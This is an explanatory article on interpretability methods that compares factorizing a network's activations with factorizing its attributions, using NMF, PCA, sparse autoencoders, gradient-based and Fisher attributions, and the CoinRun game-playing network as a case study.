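# Factorizing attributions instead of activations to find the features that drive a model's outputs

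## Activations, features and matrix factorization

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. A large network computes too many activations to inspect one at a time, so researchers often collect them in a table and factorize it. That is, they approximate the table as a combination of a small set of recurring patterns, then try to work out what each pattern represents. This procedure finds large or frequent patterns, which may not be the ones the network uses to produce its output. A smaller body of work instead factorizes attributions, which are scores for how much each activation contributed to a chosen output, or uses the output to guide the factorization in some other way.

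Researchers can easily produce the mismatch between size and use on purpose. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to answer two unrelated questions about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular entry was a one, and the hard question was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The trained networks answered both perfectly on new lists, and the two answers played the same role in the output. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report that the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last internal layer (how much the layer's numbers vary from input to input), while the hard answer accounted for around 5%. Part of the reason is that networks learn the easy answer first. Training on the hard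 question first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

### Layers, units and the activation matrix

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, and usually passes the results through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each position in the resulting list is called a unit, or neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate list of activations for each token in the sequence. At the end, it produces a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

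Most language models are transformers, in which every layer adds its results to a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Much of the work on factorization is on either this stream or the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside each layer. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) write the output of an MLP as a sum over its units, Σ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ is the activation of unit j and vⱼ is that unit's fixed vector of weights. The activation sets how much of this vector the unit adds to the residual stream.

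To study a layer over many inputs, researchers run the network on a body of data and record the activations in a matrix A. It has one row per input (for a language model, usually one row per token position) and one column per unit, so the entry aᵢⱼ is the activation of unit j on input i. These matrices can be large. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, recorded five million token positions for each model they studied. For GPT-2, a small language model with 768 numbers in its residual stream, that makes a matrix of 5,000,000 rows and 768 columns. The columns can also come from several layers. The *NMF* page in the documentation of Ecco, a software library for inspecting language models, shows how to stack the more than 18,000 MLP units of the model DistilGPT2 into one table and reduce them to 32 patterns.

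### Why researchers look for directions

Some columns of A, each of which corresponds to one unit, can be interpreted on their own. In vision models, for example, some units respond to curves and to little else. But many units respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls these units polysemantic.

One cause is that the network's features do not line up with its units. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually assume that each feature i has its own direction, a vector wᵢ with one weight per unit, and that the activations on an input are a sum h = Σ fᵢwᵢ, where fᵢ is the strength of the feature on that input. A feature that occupies a single unit is the special case where wᵢ has only one nonzero weight. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues,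 2026) gives the example of two features that occupy one unit each. Rotating the two directions by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both features. No information is lost and the directions are still perpendicular, but neither unit can be interpreted on its own.

The other cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but as Elhage and colleagues point out, the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Using these directions causes interference, since an active feature also shifts the readings along every direction that overlaps with its own. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because overlapping features are then rarely active together. Shi and colleagues work through the case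 of three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane. When only one is active, with strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and a ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. When all three are equally active, they cancel out and every reading is zero, just as if none were present.

Researchers do not know these directions in advance, so they must estimate them from A. The three standard methods below approximate A by a product of two tables, minimizing the squared error. One table holds the patterns (the components), and the other holds the strength of each pattern on each input. *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* treats the first two methods, along with several relatives, as the same factorization under different objectives or constraints, and the third fits that description almost as well.

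### Non-negative matrix factorization

NMF approximates A ≈ WH, where no entry of W or H may be negative. With n inputs, d units and k components, W is an n × k table of strengths and H is a k × d table of patterns. The objective is to minimize

‖A − WH‖² = Σᵢⱼ (aᵢⱼ − (WH)ᵢⱼ)², subject to W ≥ 0 and H ≥ 0.

Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) can only add components together. If a component contains something that an input lacks, no other component can subtract it, so NMF favors small components whose pieces occur together. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis, 2014) shows the standard demonstration, in which NMF factorizes 2,429 small photographs of faces into 49 components that represent parts such as eyes, noses, mustaches and lips. PCA on faces instead gives ghostly whole faces, and *Randomized Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) uses this contrast to explain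 NMF's appeal. On some datasets, though, NMF returns global patterns too.

The factorization also may not be unique. Suppose a layer has three units, and four inputs produce the activations (0,1,1), (1,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). One exact factorization uses the first three rows as components and builds the fourth from half of each. Another uses the three single units as components. Both have zero error, but they suggest different interpretations of what the layer represents. Gillis gives this example (with rows and columns swapped) and notes that practitioners add further constraints, most often sparsity, to narrow the choice. The user also chooses the number of components, k, often by trial and error. Finding the best W and H is NP-hard in general, so algorithms start from an initial guess and alternate between improving W with H fixed and improving H with W fixed until the error stops falling.

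A more basic obstacle for language models is that activations are often negative. The units in GPT-2's MLPs can output small negative values, which Ecco sets to zero before factorizing. Shafran and colleagues use semi-NMF, which keeps the strengths non-negative but allows negative values in the patterns.

### Principal component analysis

PCA usually starts by subtracting from each row the average row μ, which gives a centered matrix Ā. The first component is the unit-length direction v₁ along which the rows of Ā have the greatest variance. The second is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to v₁, and so on. In matrix form, the first k components are the columns of a matrix V with VᵀV = I, and the approximation is

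Ā ≈ ĀVVᵀ,

where ĀV holds the strengths. The columns of V are the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C = ĀᵀĀ/n. Maximizing variance and minimizing squared error come to the same thing here: no other k-dimensional subspace loses less. Unlike NMF, PCA has an exact and efficient solution, which is unique up to sign unless two directions tie. But there can be at most d components, all perpendicular, so PCA cannot give every feature in superposition a component of its own.

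Some analyses skip the centering and use the matrix AᵀA/n, which equals C + μμᵀ. The first component then maximizes vᵀCv + (μ·v)², the variance along v plus the squared average along v. When the average is large, the second term dominates and the first component tends to point along the average activation, as *Principal Component Analysis for Multivariate Extremes* (2026) notes. According to *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023), the centered and uncentered versions agree on the first direction when the centered one is parallel to the average. Centered PCA describes how inputs differ from one another, and the uncentered version also includes what they share.

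PCA can discard information that a network needs to produce its outputs. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components in one of their networks, it still answered the easy question perfectly, but its answers to the hard question were no better than chance until they kept at least four. Adding more easy questions to the training pushed the hard one into even later components.

### Sparse autoencoders

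A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. For a row of activations x, the encoder computes a list of strengths z and the decoder turns them back into activations:

z = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Dz + c.

E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned offsets. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of D is its direction. There are normally more latents than units (Delisle and Tan use four times as many), and their directions may overlap, so the method fits the idea of features in superposition better than PCA does. With so many latents, perfect reconstruction would be easy and uninformative, so training has to limit how many are active.

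One way is to add a penalty on the strengths, so that training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|zⱼ|, where a larger λ gives a sparser result. The other is TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths on each input, sets the rest to zero, and needs no penalty. It goes back to Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, who used it to learn features for image classification. (The k in TopK counts active latents per input, whereas in NMF and PCA it counts all the components.)

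TopK limits how many latents are active but doesn't penalize how strongly they activate, so several different sets of latents can reconstruct a strong signal equally well. Delisle and Tan trained the same TopK autoencoder on GPT-2 from different random starts and looked at the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage. On average, only 6.4% of them had a match in another run. Penalizing activation strength as well raised that to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error.

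### What the objectives reward and ignore

NMF favors patterns that add together, PCA favors a compact summary, and a sparse autoencoder favors explanations that need few latents per input. All three penalize squared error, so an error ten times as large counts a hundred times as much, and a pattern that appears on ten times as many rows counts ten times as much. Small features and rare features are therefore both more likely to be missed. In another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, features present in 10% of the data accounted for less variance than equally difficult features present in half of it, although the networks got both right.

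None of these formulas includes the model's output, so the factorization can change even when the model's behavior stays the same. Elhage and colleagues note that if you multiply a language model's word embeddings (the vectors it starts from) by a matrix M, and multiply the weights that read them by M⁻¹, you get an identical model. If M stretches one direction a hundredfold, the variance along that direction grows ten-thousandfold, which changes the factorization.

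Real language models come close to the extreme case. They contain massive activations, which are enormous values at a few units and positions. These concentrated 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a single direction in the middle layers that Delisle and Tan examined. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Rescaling the activations before training largely removes this distortion in some published autoencoders, but the training objective still does not include the model's output.

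Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found that keeping only the top 8 of 768 principal components in the middle of GPT-2 preserves about 95% of the variance but raises perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 47 to 3,441. In Salfati's summary, importance is variance times sensitivity, and PCA measures only the variance. Conversely, *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, another language model, a few units dominate the similarity between each model's activations, but removing them hardly affects the predictions.

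### Gradients, ablation and steering

Sensitivity has to be measured using the network itself, and the gradient is the measure that takes the least compute. For a target output y, such as one logit, the gradient ∂y/∂aⱼ is the rate at which y changes as activation aⱼ changes slightly. It describes small changes around one particular input and may not predict the effect of a large change.

Ablation tests a large change directly by removing an activation or a component and comparing the output before and after. To remove a direction v of length one from an activation h, it applies h ← h − (h·v)v, which removes the part of h along v and leaves the rest unchanged. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does this at all 80 layers of a model, since later layers could otherwise add the direction back, and compares the result with removing a random direction. That control matters because any edit disturbs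 the model somewhat. Removing the random direction changed the text of 42 out of 50 responses but left the behavior under study intact.

The effect of removing a value can also depend heavily on whether it is replaced with zero, its average, or a value drawn from other inputs (resample ablation). In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan replaced the strength of the dominant direction with its overall average, and the prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61. When they used the average for the same position in the text, the loss stayed at 2.60. The massive values in this model are mostly at the first token, where the overall average is badly wrong.

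Steering adds a direction instead of removing one, h ← h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers then check whether the output changes as expected. Shafran and colleagues amplify a component while a language model continues the words "I think that", and have a second model score how strongly the continuation expresses the concept and how fluent it is. Lampinen and colleagues steered their small networks along the directions for the easy and the hard answer. Each direction could flip its own answer on every test input without changing the other. The hard answer, which accounted for a small share of the variance, needed less steering than the easy one.

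## How an attribution matrix is built

An attribution matrix B has the same rows and columns as the activation matrix A, but its entry bᵢⱼ is a score for how much activation j contributed to a chosen output on input i. To build one, a researcher chooses a layer, a target output, an attribution method and usually a baseline that represents the absence of any signal, then computes one row of scores per input and stacks the rows. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) separately specify the layer at which they cut the network, the quantity they want to explain, and the inputs over which the explanation should hold.

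The cut divides the network in two. The first part computes the activations a from the input, and the second part computes the target y = f(a). The scores describe only the second part.

An image network computes the same set of channels at every position, so each position can supply a row, as each token position does in a language model. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, sampled 20 random positions from each of 500 training images per class, which gave them 10,000 rows per class.

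### Gradient times activation

The simplest score multiplies each activation by its gradient:

bⱼ = aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ.

If y is a weighted sum of the activations, y = Σ gⱼaⱼ, then the gradients are the weights and each score is the term gⱼaⱼ. In a nonlinear network, the score estimates how much y would fall if aⱼ dropped to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant as aⱼ changes. One forward pass and one backward pass give the scores for every unit.

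The assumption fails when the output has leveled off. Suppose y = min(a, 1) and a = 3. The gradient is zero, so the score is zero, even though setting a to 0 would lower y from 1 to 0. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, calls this problem gradient saturation.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a path. On a hidden layer with a baseline of zero, the path scales all the activations up together from zero to their actual values:

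bⱼ = aⱼ ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂aⱼ)(αa) dα.

In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. Its average is 1/3, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct.

The scores always add up to the change in output between the baseline and the actual activations. At point α on the path the output is f(αa), and by the chain rule it rises at the rate Σⱼ aⱼ(∂f/∂aⱼ)(αa). Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives

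Σⱼ bⱼ = f(a) − f(0).

In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over a limited number of points and compute a gradient at each one. Chormai and colleagues used 100 points for hidden activations, so the method takes far more computation than gradient times activation.

With another baseline a⁰, the path starts at a⁰ and the multiplier in front of the integral becomes aⱼ − a⁰ⱼ. Zero is a natural baseline after a ReLU, where it means that no unit is active. For language model inputs, Bau Lab lists options including zeros, padding tokens, mask tokens, an average embedding and unrelated text. The scores can depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

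Zero can be a bad starting point for word embeddings. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) scaled a sentence's word embeddings up from zero in the language model LLaMA-3.2. Near zero, the gradients were large and fell mostly on the earliest tokens, an artifact of how attention works in these models. These gradients dominated the total along the path and obscured the word "Columbia", which the plain gradient had identified as the source of the prediction "liberal".

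They also ran a test that removes the highest-scoring tokens and measures how far the log-probability of the correct next token falls. Integrated gradients beat gradient times input by more than 0.01 in only one of the twelve combinations of six models and two tasks, and did much worse in several. The integration paths in this test ran through input embeddings. A path from zero in a hidden layer can also pass through states that the model never produces, but the test does not measure how much harm that does.

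The path can also run through the inputs, with the hidden activations computed from the inputs at each point. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) does this for the language model BERT, starting from a baseline of mask tokens. A baseline can also come from a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect, such as a name. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two sets of activations, so anything the prompts share gets a score near zero. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) class both attribution patching and gradient times input as first-order gradient methods in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*.

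### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output value and distributes it backward through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its input (activation times connecting weight). If a unit's total input was 10 and a unit in the layer below contributed 3, the lower unit gets 30% of that unit's relevance. A unit's score is the sum of the shares it gets from the layer above. Since every unit passes on all the relevance it receives, the total stays the same from layer to layer, except for the shares that go to bias terms (constants added to a unit's input).

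In a ReLU network, this basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times activation. An active ReLU unit outputs its total input, so relevance divided by activation follows the same backward recursion as the gradient. The variants give different scores. Chormai and colleagues describe one that adds a small number to the denominator, which prevents huge shares when the total input is close to zero, and another that gives extra weight to positive connections. All of them take about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass.

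Chormai and colleagues show that all three methods can be written as bⱼ = aⱼcⱼ. They call c the context vector, and it holds the model's response to each activation.

| Method | Context vector entry cⱼ | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | Gradient at the actual activations | The output, in a ReLU network without biases |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Average gradient on the path from zero | f(a) − f(0) |
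| Relevance propagation | Relevance of unit j divided by aⱼ (zero if the unit is inactive) | The output, minus what biases absorb |

Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a unit over all possible subsets of the other units, need an approximation before they fit this form.

### Choosing the target output

The same layer can give very different matrices for different targets. The most common target is one logit, such as the score for the next word "Paris" or for the class "sports car". However, an activation that raises every logit equally can get a high attribution even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the logit of a rival output avoids this and narrows the explanation to what favors one output over the other. When Leino and colleagues explained why an image network classified a photograph as a sports car, the two most influential channels highlighted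 a wheel and the side of the car. When they used "sports car" minus "convertible" as the target, the most influential channel highlighted the hard top.

Networks that learn to play games often produce a value estimate, which predicts future reward. This estimate is a convenient target for attribution because it is a single number available for every input. Positive scores mark what raises the estimate, and negative scores mark what lowers it. But attributing to the value estimate can miss features that determine the network's next move without changing the predicted reward, such as which of two equally good paths is open.

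The loss, −log p(t), where t is the correct token, needs a known right answer for each input. Its gradient is

∂L/∂aⱼ = Σᵥ (pᵥ − 1[v = t]) ∂zᵥ/∂aⱼ,

where zᵥ and pᵥ are the logit and probability of token v, and 1[v = t] is one for the correct token and zero for the others. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token's logit enters with a weight of −0.5. At a probability of 0.99 the weight is only −0.01, and the weights of all the other tokens add up to 0.01. A matrix built from the loss is therefore mostly about inputs on which the model is wrong or unsure. The signs also flip, so that a positive score marks an activation that made the prediction worse.

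All these targets reduce the output to one number, which can be a poor fit for a language model because there are often several good continuations. In an example from Liu and colleagues, LLaMA-3.2 could translate a line from Dante in many ways. Explaining the logit of one candidate word would account for only one, more or less arbitrary, translation. The alternative is to ask what changes the whole output distribution.

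### The Fisher matrix

The usual measure of how far one distribution p is from another distribution q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σᵥ pᵥ log(pᵥ/qᵥ), which is zero when they are the same. Let p(v|a) be the probability of token v given the activations a. If the activations change by a small vector δ, the divergence is

KL(δ) = −Σᵥ p(v|a) [log p(v|a + δ) − log p(v|a)].

Write sᵥ for the gradient of log p(v|a) with respect to a, and Mᵥ for its matrix of second derivatives. For small δ, the expression in brackets is about sᵥᵀδ + ½δᵀMᵥδ, which gives

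KL(δ) ≈ −(Σᵥ pᵥsᵥ)ᵀδ − ½ δᵀ(Σᵥ pᵥMᵥ)δ.

The first term is zero. Since sᵥ is the gradient of a logarithm, pᵥsᵥ is just the gradient of pᵥ, and the probabilities always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero. Differentiating the equation Σᵥ pᵥsᵥ = 0 once more gives Σᵥ pᵥsᵥsᵥᵀ + Σᵥ pᵥMᵥ = 0. The second-derivative term can therefore be replaced by a product of first derivatives:

KL(δ) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = Σᵥ pᵥsᵥsᵥᵀ.

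F is the Fisher matrix. Because the first term vanishes, we can't use the KL divergence as a target and take its gradient. Liu and colleagues point out that the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so every first-order score would be zero.

In terms of the logits, F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where J holds the derivative of each logit with respect to each activation. The middle factor makes F depend on the model's confidence. If two tokens have probability 50% each, raising one logit by 0.1 gives a divergence of about ½ × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.00125. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, the 0.25 becomes 0.0099, so the same change gives a divergence about 25 times smaller.

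A model's predictions are far more sensitive to changes along some activation directions than others. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed F exactly for several layers of GPT-2. Its eigenvalues, which measure sensitivity along its main directions, fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred of 768 directions. Two small steps of equal length, as measured by the ordinary distance between activations, can thus differ a millionfold in how far they move the predictions. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) compares the Fisher measure with the distance and the angle between hidden states, and only the Fisher measure is calibrated to the divergence between outputs.

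Removing activation j makes δ equal to −aⱼ in position j and zero elsewhere, so the formula gives unit j a score of ½aⱼ²Fⱼⱼ. Here Fⱼⱼ is the average squared gradient of the log-probability over tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. The score is only an estimate, because removing a large activation is not a small change. Scores have no sign, since any change in the distribution counts as positive. The score for removing two units together is not generally the sum of their separate scores, because it also depends on the off-diagonal entry of F for that pair. *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (2023) uses the same matrix to rate the importance of a model's weights.

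Liu and colleagues keep only the direction in the final hidden state to which the distribution is most sensitive, which takes a single backward pass. They compared this target with two others, the logit of one token and the model's overall confidence, in the token-removal test described above. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the best score came from the distribution or the confidence target and was significantly better than that of the best older gradient method. This is surprising because the test measures the probability of one token, and neither of these targets uses that token.

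The margins were often small, though. For the smallest LLaMA model on one task, removing tokens chosen using the distribution lowered the log-probability by 1.32, compared with 1.30 for the single logit and 0.26 for tokens removed at random. The distribution can also be the wrong target. When the model was continuing a series of numbers, targeting the distribution diluted the influence of early numbers, apparently because most tokens in the vocabulary are not numbers.

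### Signs, sizes and normalization

A signed score shows whether an activation pushed the target up or down. Adding signed scores over many inputs or positions can hide important units, because positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose one unit scores 4, −4, 0 and 0 on four inputs, while another scores 1 on each. The signed totals are 0 and 4, so the first unit looks irrelevant. The absolute values total 8 and 4, and the squares total 32 and 4. Absolute values are a reasonable choice for ranking units by the size of their effects in either direction. Squares give more weight to rare but large effects.

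PCA minimizes squared error, so large scores dominate the result even if researchers keep the signs. Before using NMF, researchers have to split the positive and negative scores or discard the signs.

Rows can also differ greatly in size, and inputs with large gradients then dominate the factorization. Dividing each row by its length makes every input count equally. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) does this with gradients taken with respect to a model's weights, so the patterns it finds reflect each gradient's direction and not its magnitude. However, an input on which the layer hardly affects the target then counts as much as one on which the layer determines the outcome. With the loss as the target, for example, the tiny rows from confident correct predictions become as long as the rows from serious mistakes. Normalization makes sense for finding kinds of influence that recur across inputs, but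 it removes information about the strength of that influence.

### A three-channel example

Suppose that one layer of a game-playing network has three channels, which respond to background, coins and saws, and that the network's value estimate is

y = 0.1·background + 5·coin − 4·saw.

The gradient with respect to the background, coin and saw channels is (0.1, 5, −4) on every input, so gradient times activation and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give the same scores. Four inputs produce the following rows, with the channels in the same order.

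| Input | Activations | Attributions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 1, 0) | (0.6, 5, 0) | 5.6 |
| 2 | (6, 0, 1) | (0.6, 0, −4) | −3.4 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 5, 0) | 5 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −4) | −4 |

Uncentered PCA on the activations uses the matrix AᵀA, whose rows are (72, 6, 6), (6, 2, 0) and (6, 0, 2). Its top direction is about (0.99, 0.08, 0.08), which is almost pure background, and it accounts for 96% of the total squared activation. But this component is nearly useless for explaining the output. Rebuilding the activations from it alone turns inputs 1 and 2 both into about (6.0, 0.5, 0.5) and gives a value estimate of 1.1 for each, although the true values are 5.6 and −3.4. The difference between coins and saws appears only in the second component, which accounts for 2.6% of the total squared activation.

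For the attributions, BᵀB has rows (0.72, 3, −2.4), (3, 50, 0) and (−2.4, 0, 32). Its top direction, about (0.06, 1.00, −0.01), is the coin channel and accounts for 61% of the total. The second, about (−0.07, 0.01, 1.00), is the saw channel, and the two together account for 99.6%. The background had by far the largest activation, but its gradient of 0.1 made its contribution the smallest.

### Constant and varying gradients

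The attributions in this example contain no information about the four inputs that was not already in the activations. Each column of B is a column of A times a constant. In general, if the gradient is the same vector g on every input, then B = A·diag(g), and factorizing B minimizes

‖B − WH‖² = Σᵢⱼ gⱼ² (aᵢⱼ − (WH′)ᵢⱼ)²,

where H′ is H with each column j divided by gⱼ (assuming that no gⱼ is zero). This is still an approximation of the activations by a product of two tables. The only change in the objective is that an error in channel j now costs gⱼ² times as much. In the example, an error of 1 costs 0.01 in the background channel, 25 in the coin channel and 16 in the saw channel. A channel with a gradient of zero drops out of the problem.

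The new weights do fix one problem with activations, which is that rescaling a channel and its outgoing weights can change the factorization without changing the model's outputs. The channel's attributions stay the same, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the activation grows. (This applies to rescaling single channels. Rotating the activations still changes the individual scores, though not their sum.)

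One fixed set of weights can also be enough to find the units that matter. Leino and colleagues averaged the gradients over images of one class, kept the units of an image network with the strongest average influence, and set the other units in that layer to zero. They repeated this with the units that had the highest average activation, and in each case searched for the number of units that worked best. The full network recognized 14% of the chainsaws, compared with 21% when units were chosen by activation and 71% when they were chosen by influence, all without false positives. Influence also did better on the other four classes they reported, though for park benches the gap was only 71% to 63%.

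Attributions can add information about individual inputs when the gradient varies from one input to the next. This happens when one part of a network gates another, meaning that it controls whether the other part has any effect. Suppose that coins lie behind a locked door and the value estimate is 5·coin·key. With both present, the output is 5, and integrated gradients gives each channel a score of 2.5. With a coin but no key, the output is 0 and so are both scores. The coin channel has an activation of 1 in both cases, so no constant can turn its column of activations into its column of attributions. (Gradient times activation gives each channel 5 when both are present, which adds up to twice the output.)

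Real networks contain many gates, such as ReLUs, which pass or block a signal depending on their other inputs, and attention, which multiplies signals by weights that depend on the text. The part of the network after the chosen layer determines how much the gradients can vary. In a typical language model, the gradient of any one logit with respect to the final hidden state is a fixed row of the matrix that computes the logits, so attributions for that logit only rescale the columns of the activation matrix. At an earlier layer, the same logit can have a different gradient on every input.

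The choice of target can also make the gradients vary, even at the final hidden state. If the target is the logit of whichever token the model ranks first, the relevant row of the matrix changes from input to input. The loss and the Fisher matrix vary too, since both depend on the predicted probabilities. Researchers can measure this variation by comparing the context vectors across inputs. If the vectors are nearly constant, weighting the columns of A once gives almost the same factorization. If they vary, the attributions can separate inputs that have the same activation in a channel, provided the gradients are accurate.

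## Non-negative factorization of attributions

NMF cannot factorize an attribution matrix directly, because attributions can be negative. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) got around this by separating the positive and negative scores. They made an early explicit case for applying NMF to attributions instead of activations. Using only four components for a network that plays a video game, they got one for coins, one for buzzsaws and two for moving characters.

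### What researchers had proposed by 2018

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) had already suggested factorizing attributions. To summarize what the image classifier GoogLeNet computes on a single picture, they flattened a layer into a table with one row per position and one column per channel. They argued that the right values to factorize depend on the question: activations show what the network detected, gradients show what would change its behavior, and attributions show what caused the behavior it had.

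Their demonstration used NMF on activations, and every new picture needed a new factorization. They used attributions for two other purposes. One was to make a heatmap, for which they computed how much each position contributed to each of 1,000 classes and then reduced those 1,000 numbers to a few. This compresses a table of attributions, but the table's columns are classes, so it groups outputs rather than channels.

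Olah and colleagues also used attributions to make the components of one layer fit those of a later layer. They split each activation into several entries, one per later component, in proportion to the size of its attribution to each. For example, an activation of 6 with attributions of 2 and −1 to two later components becomes entries of 4 and 2. If a channel feeds different later components in different parts of the image, factorizing this larger table of activations tends to put those uses into separate components. They were not confident that this was the best way to do it.

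### The game and the network

The game, CoinRun, generates a new level for every attempt. A character runs and jumps past chasms, enemies and stationary buzzsaws to reach a coin at the far end. The coin is the only reward, so the network's value estimate is in effect the estimated chance of finishing the level, slightly discounted for time. The network has no memory. It receives one frame of 64 × 64 pixels, with the character's speed drawn in the top left corner, and outputs a probability for each action and the value estimate.

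Hilton and colleagues worked on the third of the network's five convolutional layers, called 2b, which has 32 channels. They found the other layers much harder to interpret. They had designed the network to make interpretation easier, using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12, which concentrated the features that identify objects in layer 2b. Other networks may not concentrate these features in one layer.

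### The algorithm

The method has five steps.

1. Sample a few thousand frames, spaced well apart, from the network's play.
2. For each frame, compute integrated gradients of the value estimate at layer 2b, with a baseline of zero and ten points along the path.
3. Turn every position in every frame into a row. This gives a matrix B with 32 columns, one per channel.
4. Separate B into its positive part B⁺ = max(B, 0) and its negative part B⁻ = max(−B, 0), and stack one on top of the other.
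5. Apply NMF to the stacked matrix, which gives B⁺ ≈ W⁺H and B⁻ ≈ W⁻H.

Both halves use the same table of components H, so B ≈ (W⁺ − W⁻)H. Each component is a group of channels. Its strength at a given position measures how much the group raised the value estimate (in W⁺) or lowered it (in W⁻). Hilton and colleagues call these effects good news and bad news.

In the three-channel example from the previous section, the split gives eight rows, three of which contain only zeros. The other five are:

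| Row | Background | Coin | Saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, positive part | 0.6 | 5 | 0 |
| Input 2, positive part | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3, positive part | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Input 2, negative part | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Input 4, negative part | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The best two components are about (0.06, 1.00, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are the coin and the saw. Together they account for 99.3% of the total squared attribution. The coin component has a strength of about 5 in the positive rows of inputs 1 and 3, and the saw component has a strength of 4 in the negative rows of inputs 2 and 4.

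NMF on the activations does worse with two components. One component is almost pure background, and the other is either the coin or the saw (both give the same error), so one of the two objects that matter is missing. With three components, it recovers all three channels exactly, so attributions help in this example only when there are fewer components than channels.

Hilton and colleagues mention that they could have placed the two parts side by side, giving each channel a positive column and a negative column. Suppose two channels are always active together, and one contributes 3 while the other contributes −1. Stacking the parts puts these scores in different rows, where no component can link them, but placing the parts side by side lets one component hold both. The drawbacks are that there are twice as many columns and that a channel that sometimes helps and sometimes hurts becomes two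 unrelated columns.

### How the components compare with activation NMF

Hilton and colleagues report that NMF also works on activations, but that applying it to attributions usually produces more salient features when the number of components is small. They say this is because an attribution reflects both what a unit responds to and whether the response matters.

They support this with a visual comparison. To see what a component detects, they collected the image patches that activate it most strongly and labeled them by hand. Their four attribution components show buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the player or enemies moving right. The first four components of an activation NMF show a short wall, the speed display or the left edge of the screen, a long wall, and the left end of a platform.

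The explanation is plausible, since walls and platforms appear throughout a level while the coin appears only at the end. But the two results are not fully comparable, because the activation factorization used 16 components and the attribution factorization used four. Of the 16, one responds to coins, two to buzzsaws, and one to characters moving right. The other 12 show parts of the scenery, the edge of the screen or the speed display. So activation NMF also found most of the important objects, along with many unimportant ones. A fairer test would fit both factorizations with four components, from several random starts, and measure how much of the network's behavior each set accounts for.

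Using attributions does not guarantee interpretable components either. Hilton and colleagues trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two for each number of levels, and used the method to extract eight components from each network. Two researchers judged whether each component focused consistently on the same objects and had sensible attributions. On average, they rated 20% of components as interpretable for networks trained on 100 levels and 84% for those trained on 100,000. The networks trained on 100 levels finished under 65% of new levels, compared with over 99% for those trained on 100,000.

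Hilton and colleagues suggest that a network trained on few levels can memorize them, so it doesn't need features that apply everywhere. The ratings were noisy, though. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the components as interpretable and the other 8.75%.

The components also helped trace particular errors. In one frame, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin. In another, it dropped from 94% to 85% when the crouching player activated the buzzsaw component. In one failed level, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it, and the network, which has no memory, steered the player into it.

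### The editing test

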